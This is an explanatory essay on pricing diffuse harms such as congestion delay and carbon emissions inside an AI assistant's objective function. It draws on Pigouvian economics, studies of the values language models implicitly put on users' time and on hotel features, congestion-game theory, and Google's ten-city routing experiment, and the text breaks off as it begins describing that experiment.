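# Pricing diffuse externalities inside an AI assistant's objective function

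## What it means to price a harm inside an assistant's objective

An AI assistant is software that plans and carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as choosing a route, booking a trip or scheduling the charging of an electric car. It normally ranks the available options by how well they serve the user. Many options also cause small harms to other people, through congestion, pollution or the depletion of a shared resource. One proposal is to price these harms in the ranking, so that an option loses value in proportion to the harm it does.

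Suppose a navigation assistant can send a commuter over a bridge or along a ring road at rush hour. The bridge is four minutes faster, but it is nearly full, and one more car on it delays about 600 other drivers by one second each, or ten minutes in total. On the ring road, the same car would cause two minutes of total delay. The harm on the bridge is diffuse because no driver there will notice losing one second. An assistant that counts only its own user's travel time will choose the bridge, and will do the same for every other commuter who asks.

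*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated city traffic under route recommendations from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varied the share of vehicles that followed them. As that share rose, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads. In light traffic the recommendations reduced carbon dioxide emissions, so the case for a price applies only when roads are busy.

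### The formula

With prices in its objective, the assistant chooses the action *a* that has the highest score:

score(*a*) = *B*(*a*) − Σₕ *p*ₕ × *q*ₕ(*a*)

Here *B*(*a*) is the benefit to the user, in money. The sum runs over the kinds of harm *h*, such as minutes of delay or kilograms of carbon dioxide. The quantity of each harm that the action causes is *q*ₕ(*a*), and *p*ₕ is its internal price, the amount the assistant subtracts per unit of harm, though nobody pays it.

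If a minute is worth 30 cents to the commuter, the bridge is worth $1.20 more to them than the ring road. If the assistant also prices other people's delay at 30 cents a minute, the bridge scores $1.20 minus $3.00, or −$1.80, and the ring road scores −$0.60, so the ring road is the better choice. The bridge causes eight more minutes of delay than the ring road, so the two routes score equally at an internal price of 15 cents a minute (8 × $0.15 = $1.20). This break-even price is often more useful than the scores, because people who value a stranger's minute at more than 15 cents should all choose the ring road, even if they disagree about most other things.

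With this price, the assistant would still send some commuters across the bridge. A commuter who would save twelve minutes gains $3.60 from crossing, more than the $2.40 of extra delay to others.

### Private cost and social cost

The reasoning behind the formula comes from the economics of externalities. An externality is an uncompensated cost or benefit of an action to people who did not choose it. In *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) describes the result as a gap between private and social costs. A polluter considers only its own costs and profits, not the costs to its neighbours, so it produces too much.

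The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic description of this pattern in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920). One person provides a paid service to another and in doing so incidentally helps or harms third parties, but nobody can make those who benefit pay or enforce compensation for those who are harmed. Pigou's examples included factory smoke and cars that wear out the surface of the road. An assistant fits this description closely, because its provider (the company that trains or operates it) serves the user while strangers on the bridge lose seconds of their time.

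In modern terms, the marginal private cost of driving over the bridge is the commuter's own time and fuel for that one trip. The marginal external cost is the harm to others from one more unit of the activity. Here, one more car imposes $3.00 of harm. The two add up to the marginal social cost. A Pigouvian price is a charge equal to the marginal external cost, and it gives the driver a reason to weigh the full cost of the trip. The right charge varies with traffic. At three in the morning, one more car delays almost nobody, so the charge should be close to zero.

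Pigou also explained that the two parties to a service cannot fix the harm by changing their contract, because the harm falls outside it. The same holds for a provider and a user who agree on the assistant's settings. Pigou's remedy was for the state to tax harmful activities and subsidise helpful ones, and one of his examples was the British petrol duty, which paid for roads. The economist Ronald Coase later argued that the affected people could sometimes bargain their way to a solution. Helbling notes that bargaining needs clear property rights, good information and low transaction costs. Transaction costs would be too high for six hundred drivers to negotiate over one second each.

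An assistant's objective should not count every loss to a third party. When an assistant books a cheaper hotel, the more expensive hotel loses a customer. Pigou considered a similar case, in which a new production method lowers the price of existing producers' goods. He argued that their loss is not a social cost, because buyers gain as much as the producers lose. An assistant that counted the hotel's loss against the booking would be protecting the hotel from competition. However, Pigou's argument considers only the total money gained and lost, so it will not satisfy people who care about how those gains and losses are distributed.

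### Direct and social alignment

The conventional answer to an externality is a tax. Part of the case for putting the price in the assistant instead rests on a distinction that Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw in *Aligned with Whom?* between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever this does to other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Externalities account for the difference. The assistant that sends every commuter over the bridge is directly aligned, and engineering it to pursue the same goal more effectively would only make it fill the bridge more effectively.

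Korinek and Balwit describe social alignment as internalising externalities, which need not mean eliminating them. Until recently, society imposed its norms on the people and firms that run AI systems and relied on them to pass those norms on. Pricing a harm inside an assistant's objective instead imposes a norm on the system directly. Korinek and Balwit think such direct norms are increasingly desirable because an operator may ignore society's norms or fail to build a system that follows them.

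Society agrees on how to rank some outcomes and disagrees about many others, so its preferences give only a partial ordering. Putting a price on a harm produces a complete ordering, which ranks even the options over which reasonable people differ. The break-even price, at which two options come out equal, helps show when this matters. The disagreement doesn't affect the choice if every serious estimate of the harm falls on the same side of that price. If estimates fall on both sides, whoever picked the number has settled a dispute that society had left open.

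Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe alignment as a balance among the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, for example by creating negative externalities, or society at the user's expense, for example by unduly limiting the user's freedom for a collective goal. They leave open how to make "disproportionately" precise. An internal price is one way to do so, but it can be set too low or too high, and a price that is too high takes more from users than it gives to anyone else.

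Taxes have some advantages over an internal price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax the AI industry: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute costs and gains, and to fund oversight. An internal price raises no revenue, so it can only correct harmful activity. A toll also deters some trips, whereas an assistant asked to find a route can only choose among routes. Faivre and Cen warn that some harms, such as privacy loss and discrimination, may be poorly suited to taxation. The same caution applies to internal prices, which suit harms like delay and emissions that get worse gradually and that nobody has a right to avoid entirely.

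### Where the number comes from

The two main sources for the size of a price are damage estimates and limits that somebody has already adopted. A damage estimate puts a money value on what one more unit of harm does to the people it reaches. For carbon dioxide, this is the social cost of carbon, the estimated worldwide damage from one more tonne. A limit, such as an emissions target or a cap on pumping from an aquifer, implies a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable result would improve if the limit were one unit looser.

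The British government values carbon by the second method, using the cost of the most expensive reduction its climate targets require. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a central figure of £273 a tonne for 2025, with a range of 50% either way. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) defends the method as more transparent and less dependent on uncertain estimates of damage. But the method's own estimates are also uncertain. For 2040, the government's model gave £576 a tonne, while the median of the models behind the United Nations climate panel's work was £326. A target also reflects a legislature's earlier judgement about damage. The two methods should give the same number only if the target is set where cutting one more tonne costs as much as the damage it prevents.

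British practice is also a useful precedent because officials use the carbon value to compare policies, and nobody pays it as a tax. The UK government notes that the value will not affect private behaviour unless something turns it into an incentive. An assistant needs no such incentive, because its ranking determines, or at least strongly shapes, what a private person does. A carbon value that would only have informed a decision in a ministry therefore affects what people do on the road.

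### Three places for a price

The most direct way to price a harm is to add an explicit cost to a planner or router, a program that adds up the costs along each possible plan and returns the plan with the lowest total. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in ten American cities in which Google Maps raised the "perceived cost" of selected congested road segments, which steered some trips elsewhere. The price in a planner can be an exact number that engineers can read, change overnight and show to an auditor. But the planner multiplies that price by an estimate of the quantity of harm, and an exact price doesn't make a poor estimate more accurate.

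Designers can also price a harm through training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward, and designers can subtract a penalty for harm from that reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) did this in small simulated grid worlds in *Be Considerate*. Their reward is a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and, once it finishes its task, the return that others can then expect, with weights they call "caring coefficients".

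*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) reuses one of their earlier examples, which shows how the size of the weight changes what an agent does. The agent has to reach an exit and loses 1 for each step. The shortest path crosses a garden whose owner, Alice, loses 20 if anyone walks on the flowers. With a weight of 0 on Alice, the agent tramples the garden. With a weight of 1, it takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence that prevents Alice's loss of 20 but forces a third character, Bob, to go the long way round. A weight of 1 counts Alice's loss at exactly its full value, as a Pigouvian price would.

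The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. Alamdari and colleagues point out that an agent penalised on finishing may have an incentive never to finish. They prove that this problem disappears under certain conditions, including that every step reduces the agent's reward and that the agent does not discount the future. They also test a version that penalises making others worse off but gives no credit for making them better off. This departs from Pigou's approach, which is to subsidise benefits as well as tax harms.

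A training reward can put an exact price on a harm, but the trained model's behaviour may not match that price. An agent in a small grid world can learn something close to the best policy for its reward, but there is no such assurance for a large model trained on many objectives at once. The large model's designers cannot look up the price it learned, and changing that price requires more training.

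Written guidance is the loosest of the three. Language model developers publish documents that describe how a model should behave, and the model applies them by judgement. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that good judgement adapts to new situations better than fixed rules do, "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic's summary of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, mentions heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model acting for a user should fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

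Neither phrase specifies how many minutes of a user's time a model should give up to save a stranger one minute. Guidance like this can't supply an exact number, although the model's choices will still imply one. A developer could write a figure into the text and have the model do the arithmetic, or have it call a planner that already contains the price. The exactness would then come from the calculation and would last only as long as the model used that calculation.

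### What the formula leaves open

The bridge example was easy because it assumed the answers to several hard questions. It valued both the commuter's benefit and the strangers' loss at 30 cents a minute. A traveller's preference for a direct flight has no obvious rate, and without one an assistant can't weigh it against the harm from a tonne of carbon. The example also assumed the price was known. Published estimates for carbon differ severalfold, so an assistant needs either a single figure or a rule for handling a range.

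Subtracting the full cost of the delay a commuter causes assumes that the bridge has no toll. If the commuter already pays for the delay through a toll, the subtraction charges for the same harm twice. Governments also disagree about the right price for a harm, and one assistant may serve users in a hundred countries. The harm from a tonne of carbon spreads beyond the country of the user who caused it.

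The ten minutes of delay were the effect of adding one car while everyone else's route stayed fixed, but an assistant with millions of users moves many cars at once, so it is unclear how much delay to attribute to each one. It is also unclear how much pollution to attribute to charging a car, because the power station that responds when the car plugs in may be much dirtier than the grid's average. The commuter, the provider and the city that owns the bridge could each claim the right to set the 30-cent figure, and they would probably choose different numbers.

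## A travel-booking assistant: measuring the user's benefit in the same unit as the harm

An assistant can subtract a price for harm only if the user's benefit is in the same unit. Suppose a traveller can take a flight or a train for the same fare. The flight is two hours faster but produces 150 kilograms more carbon dioxide. At $100 a tonne, the extra emissions count for $15, but the assistant can't weigh that against two hours without a dollar value for the traveller's time. The flight is the better choice for anyone who values their time at more than $7.50 an hour.

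### Money, time and wellbeing

Economists usually put a monetary value on travel time through willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to save an hour of travel. A scoping study for Britain's Department for Transport defines this value as the benefit of a little more time divided by the benefit of a little more income. Extra income matters less to people who already have a lot, so the ratio rises with income even if an hour matters equally to everyone. Measuring benefits in money therefore gives more weight to what richer people want.

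An assistant could measure in minutes instead, so that everyone's hour counts the same, but it would then have to convert the $15 of emissions into minutes. That $15 equals 45 minutes for someone who values time at $20 an hour and 90 minutes for someone who values it at $10, so income affects the result again unless everyone gets the same conversion rate. The value of a minute also depends on how it is spent. US federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting, according to a comparison by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department. The British study cites research in which car users valued saving an hour most on a bus, less in a car and least on a train.

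Wellbeing is closest to what people ultimately care about. Some British officials measure it in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for a year. A Department for Transport review compares life satisfaction with how people feel from moment to moment and whether they find life worthwhile. An option that is better on one of these measures may be worse on another. The WELLBY is also too coarse for a booking assistant, because no survey could detect the effect of one quicker train on a year's life satisfaction.

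Money is the most practical of the three units, since fares and most published prices for harm are already stated in it, but it needs a correction for its bias towards richer users.

### Estimating willingness to pay from choices

People often can't say what an hour or a direct flight is worth to them, but their choices reveal it. The standard tool is the multinomial logit model, which gives every option *j* a score called its utility:

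*V*(*j*) = *b*₀ × price(*j*) + Σₖ *b*ₖ × *x*ₖ(*j*)

Here *x*ₖ(*j*) is the amount of attribute *k* that the option has, such as hours saved, and *b*ₖ is the weight on that attribute. The price coefficient *b*₀ is normally negative. The probability of choosing an option rises with its utility:

*P*(*j*) = exp *V*(*j*) / Σᵢ exp *V*(*i*)

Analysts fit the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely. Willingness to pay for one more unit of an attribute is the price rise that would exactly cancel its benefit:

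WTPₖ = −*b*ₖ / *b*₀

If a saved hour adds 0.4 to utility and each dollar subtracts 0.02, the hour is worth $20. The coefficients have no fixed scale, so someone who chooses more consistently might have coefficients twice as large, 0.8 and −0.04. The hour is still worth $20 because the ratio is the same. The method also works for a harm such as emissions, if the options differ in how much of it they cause.

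People's choices are imperfect evidence of what is good for them. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that people give in to temptation, settle for the first adequate option and keep up habits when better alternatives exist. They propose that a recommender should estimate the benefit of an outing minus its travel cost, and recommend it only if the user is likely to benefit overall. An assistant that learns only from past bookings would treat a habit of overpaying for taxis as evidence that the user values time highly, and would then accept more harm to save that user a few minutes.

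### What language models will pay for a hotel room

A booking assistant built on a language model makes trade-offs even if nobody tells it what anything is worth. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured these trade-offs by asking three models to choose between pairs of rooms for a user. They generated 240 random pairs using the room features from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, so they could compare the models' results with the guests'. The table shows some of the values, in Hong Kong dollars a night, when the models knew nothing about the user.

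| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less and the club more than the guests did. This was partly due to wording, because the club had a longer description than the other features, and shortening it roughly halved the club's value. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365.

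Information about the user had larger effects. When the user had chosen the more expensive room three times in the past, the models valued club access at six to ten times as much as they did without that history. The researchers also tried personas, short descriptions of the user in the model's instructions. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's choices implied a value of HK$92,562 (about US$12,000) a night for the club, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Price probably had little effect on those choices, and dividing by a price coefficient close to zero gives a very large number. If that figure went into an assistant's score as the user's benefit, no realistic charge for harm would change the booking. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheapest room, so its choices implied no measurable value for comfort.

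*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 choices among New York hotels. Five nearly always picked the hotel listed first. For the 20 models with reliable estimates, one more point on a ten-point review scale was worth between $68 and $1,071 at a nightly rate of $250, with a median of $269. Published estimates for human bookers run from about zero to $61. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict how they traded price against quality. The estimate was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller Mini and $500 for the smallest, Nano. If a hotel rated one point higher cost the same but caused $150 more harm, an assistant using GPT-5.4's valuation would reject it and one using Mini's would book it, even if both priced harm identically.

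These dollar values also depend on how the researcher asks. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, Phi-4 Mini's value for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of the models changed less, so Kireyev's comparisons between them are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

A new user has no past bookings to learn from. For this case, *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a model reads a traveller's profile and estimates the values in pounds. For example, given the profile of a 63-year-old Londoner with a free public transport pass, the model estimates how much he would pay to avoid changing trains or buses. The user can at least inspect and correct the resulting figure. But a profile is only a proxy for what someone wants, and *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) warns that models given a persona may fall back on stereotypes or follow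 the persona inconsistently.

### What they accept for a user's time and comfort

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to accept or refuse money in return for an inconvenience to the user. Offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000, and a model's price for an inconvenience was the offer it accepted half the time. The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the price of a five-kilometre walk from €1.64 for Llama 3.3 to €22.25 for GPT-4o. Translating the question about waiting from English into Chinese raised Llama's price from about €1 to more than €1,000. In at least one scenario each, the models also undervalued or refused money that came with no inconvenience.

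Newer models still give different values for a user's time. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (October 2026), He, Goethals and colleagues offered five of them between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay to a user's appointment, changing only the user's country. Averaged over the models, the price was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. GLM-5.2's prices were $6.30 and $1.10, a much wider gap in relative terms. Average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. He, Goethals and colleagues don't judge whether this is fair, since wages and living costs differ. But in an objective that also prices harm, using GLM-5.2's figures would value an African user's hour at less than a fifth of a European user's.

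The evidence on travel time is more reassuring. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank 13 driving options that differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road. They varied the driver's income, sex, age, education and reason for travelling. When the options came from an earlier survey of human drivers, GPT-4o's rankings implied an average value of time of $7.92 an hour, within the inflation-adjusted human range of $6.02 to $10.56. The values were generally higher for business trips and commutes than for leisure trips, as they are for people.

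However, the model responded too weakly to income. Its value of time was $6.74 for a driver earning $15 an hour and $8.77 for one earning $50. GPT-4o's value of time also rose when Yan and colleagues raised the cost of saving time across the whole list of options, as people's does in surveys. An average that resembles people's in one test is therefore weak evidence of the value a model would apply to a particular booking. A provider would do better to supply the figure or ask the user for it.

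### Should richer users be allowed to cause more harm?

Even if the assistant estimates each user's willingness to pay perfectly, it can let a richer user impose a harm that it doesn't allow a poorer user to impose. Suppose two users differ only in income, and each could save 30 minutes by taking an option that causes $6 of harm to others. The richer user values time at $20 an hour, so the saving is worth $10 and the assistant accepts the harm. The poorer user values time at $10 an hour, so the saving is worth $5 and the assistant refuses.

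Tolls have a similar effect, because richer drivers are more willing to pay them. But when a driver pays a $6 toll, the city can spend that $6 on the people who suffer from the traffic. A richer user pays nothing under an internal price, so the objection is stronger here than for tolls.

The assistant could instead use the same value of time for everybody, as governments often do when they compare transport projects. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2025) sets the value for each category of trip as a percentage of an average hourly income. Caltrans lists the federal figures as $21.80 an hour for local personal trips and $28.20 for trips between cities. At $21.80 an hour, saving 30 minutes counts as $10.90 for both users, so the assistant accepts the $6 of harm for both.

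A standard value can serve poorer users badly in another way. The scoping study for the Department for Transport gives the example of a low-income housing estate that could get either a tram or a better bus service. Tram tickets cost more, and the residents would rather save money than time, so a standard value overstates what the tram is worth to them. A booking assistant could make the same mistake by paying $8 extra for a ticket that saves the poorer user 30 minutes. At the standard value this looks like a gain of $2.90, but the user would consider it a loss of $3.

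The assistant can avoid this by calculating the user's net benefit at the user's own value of time, then multiplying the result by the ratio of the standard value of time to the user's. For the poorer user, this multiplier is 2.18. The expensive ticket still scores below zero, while a free saving of 30 minutes counts as $10.90, as it does for the richer user.

This multiplier is a kind of equity weight, which counts money as worth more when a poorer person loses it. For consistency, the $6 of harm should also count for more if it falls on poorer people. The Green Book, the British government's guide to appraisal, provides such weights. The scoping study finds them hard to apply to transport projects, partly because landlords can capture the benefits through higher rents. For an assistant, the difficulty would be knowing or guessing its users' incomes.

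Defenders of individual values can reply that people value their time differently for reasons other than income. Someone on the way to a job interview has more to lose from a delay than someone on the way to a café, and a single standard value ignores this. The scoping study cites evidence that income matters much less once analysts account for the distance and purpose of a trip. A standard value that varies with the purpose of the trip would therefore keep some of the differences that ought to count, without favouring users for being rich.

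### Reward has no natural unit

The problem is harder when designers include a harm as a penalty in a reinforcement learning reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so a reward of 5 has meaning only relative to the other rewards the same agent can get. To include effects on somebody else, designers have to decide how many points of one agent's reward equal a point of another's.

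The caring coefficients in Alamdari and colleagues' *Be Considerate* are one way to set that rate. The coefficient α₁ multiplies the agent's own reward, and α₂ multiplies the value to others.

In one experiment, two agents take turns in a small grid world where each must collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory in order to make a box. With α₁ fixed at 1 and α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't finish. With a small positive α₂, the first agent puts the key back. With larger values, it also carries extra wood to the factory for the second agent and leaves the key near the entrance. The two agents' combined reward is highest at a middle value of α₂, because at high values the first agent gives up more reward than the second gains.

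In a second experiment, both agents worked at the same time. If the first agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. If it returns the key after use, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the break-even weight α₂ is 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, and the scores become −33 and −25. This changes which agent waits but leaves the total at −58.

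These break-even weights depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplied the first agent's own rewards by ten, it would lose 10 by returning the key, and the break-even weight would rise to about 0.11. An agent with a weight of 0.05 would return the key on the original scale but keep it on the new one, although nothing in the grid world had changed. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales. They suggest adjusting the caring coefficients to compensate, but say the right values may be hard to find.

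In the grid world, both agents lose 1 point of reward for every step they take, which gives them a rough common unit. A booking assistant trained on users' ratings has no such unit linking its reward to a stranger's delay. Its designers could link the two by including the fare in the reward at a fixed rate. If each dollar of fare lowers the reward by 0.05, then $6 of harm should lower it by 0.3, however they scaled the rest of the reward.

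## Google's ten-city routing experiment: a congestion price inside a navigation app

Congestion is the easiest harm to weigh against a user's benefit, because both can be measured in minutes of driving. Google tested a congestion penalty on real roads in its ten-city Google Maps experiment. Whether such a penalty helps depends on how many drivers respond to it and which other roads they can use.

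### A price on two roads

The standard model of the problem goes back to Pigou and has only two roads. Commuters choose between a ring road, which always takes one hour, and a bridge, which takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of commuters who use it. The bridge therefore takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. Since it is never slower than the ring road, drivers who care only about their own time all take it, and every trip lasts an hour.

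If a share *x* of drivers takes the bridge, the average trip in hours is

*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1

The average travel time is smallest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 45 minutes. Half the drivers then cross the bridge in 30 minutes, and the other half spend an hour on the ring road, which is no longer than before.

The selfish total is 4/3 of the best possible total. The highest such ratio in a class of networks is called its price of anarchy. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, gives 4/3 as the price of anarchy when delay rises linearly with traffic. Even perfect pricing can't cut total travel time on such networks by more than a quarter. If delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, the ratio can reach about 2.15, so pricing can save more.

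To find the price that produces the best split, suppose that *x* drivers use a road and each takes ℓ(*x*). Their total time is *x* × ℓ(*x*), and one more driver raises it by

ℓ(*x*) + *x* × ℓ′(*x*)

Here ℓ′(*x*) is the slope of the delay function, or how much longer each trip takes as traffic grows. The extra driver bears ℓ(*x*). The remaining *x* × ℓ′(*x*) is the delay to everyone else, and a toll of that size is called a marginal-cost toll.

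On the bridge the slope is 1, so the toll is *x*. A driver who adds the toll to the travel time counts 2*x* hours for the bridge and 1 hour for the ring road. The two are equal at *x* = 1/2, so drivers who each pursue their own interest now produce the best split. If all drivers trade off time and money in the same way, marginal-cost tolls achieve this on any network. An assistant could do the same without charging anyone by adding *x* × ℓ′(*x*) to the travel time of each road it considers.

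Real delay functions have more parts. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, give the form that the US Bureau of Public Roads proposed in 1964:

ℓ(*x*) = *t* × (1 + α(*x*/*k*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the travel time on an empty road, *k* is the road's capacity, and α and β are numbers that analysts fit to data. For this function, the marginal-cost toll is β times the delay each driver already suffers. If β is 4, a common choice, and traffic adds three minutes to everyone's trip, each extra car delays other people by a total of 12 minutes. A navigation app already estimates travel times with and without traffic, so the only other number it would need is β.

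The price does not have to be exact. If every driver's assistant sets the price at half the correct level, two thirds of the drivers take the bridge and the average trip takes about 47 minutes. If the price is double the correct level, one third take the bridge and the average is the same. The average trip takes 45 minutes with the best split and 60 with no price, so a price that is wrong by a factor of two still achieves 89% of the possible saving. In simulations of five cities, Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, similarly found that drivers could collectively save a significant amount of time if a central routing scheme gave moderate weight to the social good.

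### When only some drivers follow the price

A provider can price congestion only for its own users. Suppose a share *a* of the commuters, no more than half, use an assistant that adds the marginal-cost toll. At least half of all drivers are still on the bridge, so the assistant never sees the bridge as cheaper than the ring road, and it sends its users by the ring road. Everybody else crosses the bridge in 1 − *a* hours. The average trip is

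(1 − *a*) × (1 − *a*) + *a* × 1 = (1 − *a*)² + *a*

With a fifth of drivers using the assistant, this comes to 0.84 hours.

| Share of drivers using the price | Users' trip | Other drivers' trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 min | 60 min |
| 2% | 60 min | 58.8 min | 58.8 min |
| 20% | 60 min | 48 min | 50.4 min |
| 50% | 60 min | 30 min | 45 min |

When 20% of drivers follow the price, they achieve 64% of the possible saving, and adoption beyond 50% adds no further saving. No user's trip is longer than it would have been without the price. But at 20% adoption, each user could save 12 minutes by switching to an app that ignores other people's delay, so a provider that prices congestion may lose users who compare routes.

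Partial adoption always helps on these two roads, but Brown proves that on other networks it can be worse than no adoption. His worst case needs only three roads. Suppose half of the drivers use the assistant. The bridge now takes one hour when half of all drivers are on it, and proportionally less when fewer are. A coast road always takes two hours. A back road always takes one hour, but the assistant's users can't take it, perhaps because the provider keeps them out of residential areas.

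Without a price, the assistant's users fill the bridge and the other drivers take the back road, so every trip lasts an hour. With the marginal-cost price, the assistant counts an extra hour for the bridge, which makes it indifferent between the bridge and the coast road. A slightly higher price would make it prefer the coast road. If its users move there, the other drivers switch from the back road to the bridge until the bridge again takes an hour. The assistant's users now drive for two hours and the other drivers still drive for one, so the average trip rises to 1.5 hours. Nobody gains, because the drivers who switched to the bridge already had a one-hour route.

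If delays grow linearly with traffic and a share *a* of drivers, up to half, adopts the price, the average trip can take up to 1 + *a* times as long. This limit peaks at 1.5 when half adopt, then falls back to 1 as adoption becomes universal. Partial adoption can therefore do more damage than selfish routing, whose worst case is 4/3. If delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, the factor can reach 3. At 2% adoption, however, the limit is only 1.02 with linear delays and 1.08 with fourth-power delays, so a small provider risks little.

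Brown's limits apply to series-parallel networks, which are networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. On these networks, the drivers who ignore the price never lose time as a group. Any overall loss falls on the drivers who follow the price, in this case the assistant's own users.

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, identify conditions that rule out this kind of failure. On a series-parallel network, more adoption never increases total travel time if every driver can use every route that the roads physically allow.

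A single banned turn can violate the condition on routes. Suppose 2,000 drivers make a trip in two stages. In each stage they can take a wide road, which always takes one hour, or a narrow road, which takes one hour for every thousand drivers on it. A banned turn at the junction prevents anyone from taking the wide road in both stages. A separate highway always takes three hours. Without a price, half the drivers take the narrow road in the first stage and half in the second, so every trip takes two hours and the total is 4,000 hours.

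Now 1,000 of these drivers adopt the price. They count an extra hour for the narrow road, which makes their route look no better than the highway, so they may take the highway. The other 1,000 then use the narrow road in both stages, which still takes them two hours. The narrow roads are as full as before, and the total has risen to 5,000 hours. If the turn were legal, the 1,000 who adopted the price could take the wide road twice and spend only two hours each.

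Real cities have banned turns, weight limits and residents-only streets, so they don't meet these conditions exactly. A provider therefore can't assume that the correct price for each road will help the city as a whole, and has a reason to test it. These examples were built as worst cases, so they don't show that a price will usually backfire.

### Demand, sensitivity and size

A toll set in advance depends on a forecast of traffic. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show this with the original bridge and ring road. If a planner expects only a quarter of the usual commuters, the marginal-cost toll on the bridge is equivalent to a quarter of an hour of travel time. If all the commuters then turn up, three quarters of them take the bridge, and the average trip takes about 49 minutes instead of 45.

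That toll is still better than none, but on other networks a toll based on a bad forecast can be worse than no toll. In one example from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, a shortcut links two roads that slow down with traffic. When demand is half what the planner expected, the tolls keep drivers off the shortcut even though the roads have room for them, and each trip takes 75 minutes instead of 60.

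Sometimes one fixed toll is right for every level of demand. On the bridge, a toll of half an hour has no effect when fewer than half of the usual commuters turn up, and otherwise it keeps the number on the bridge at the best level. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such tolls exist on any network whose roads all follow the Bureau of Public Roads formula with the same β, though some may have to be negative. A navigation app depends less on this result because it can recalculate its price as traffic changes, but it still has to predict how busy a road will be when the driver gets there.

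Drivers also differ in how strongly they respond to a price. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, study tolls that depend only on each road's own traffic and delay function. They prove that if some drivers may be almost indifferent to tolls, any such rule that improves the worst case across all networks must increase delay on at least one network. On networks of separate parallel roads, however, a variant of the marginal-cost toll never increases delay.

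The theorem matters for an internal price because drivers who don't use the assistant don't respond to that price. The assistant's users may also respond unequally, because a penalty in dollars equals more minutes for someone with a lower value of time. Stating the penalty in minutes removes this difference. A provider that can see the whole network could also calculate its penalties jointly instead of one road at a time, in which case the theorem would not apply.

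The toll formula also assumes that each driver is too small to affect traffic noticeably. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. With linear delays and no toll, drivers can settle into a pattern with up to 2.5 times the total travel time of the best one. Marginal-cost tolls raise this worst case to 3 times. The best pattern is still stable under these tolls, but a bad one may be stable too. A different toll, also calculated road by road, lowers the worst case to about 2.01 times.

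These figures are of little use for a single car, which barely affects traffic, but a provider can redirect thousands of cars at once. Suppose every commuter uses the same assistant, and it prices the traffic it currently sees. With everyone on the bridge, the price is one hour, so the assistant counts the bridge as a two-hour trip and sends everybody to the ring road, which saves no one any time. The price on the empty bridge then drops to zero, and the assistant sends everybody back. To avoid this, the assistant has to price the traffic that its own recommendations will produce. At the best split, the right price is half an hour of delay per driver, even if the provider moves all the drivers together.

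### The experiment

Google's study, "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions", appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. In their July account, Arora and Kreidieh describe it as the first large real-world study of using navigation platforms to improve traffic. The ten cities included Atlanta, Chicago, Los Angeles, Salt Lake City, San Francisco and Seattle.

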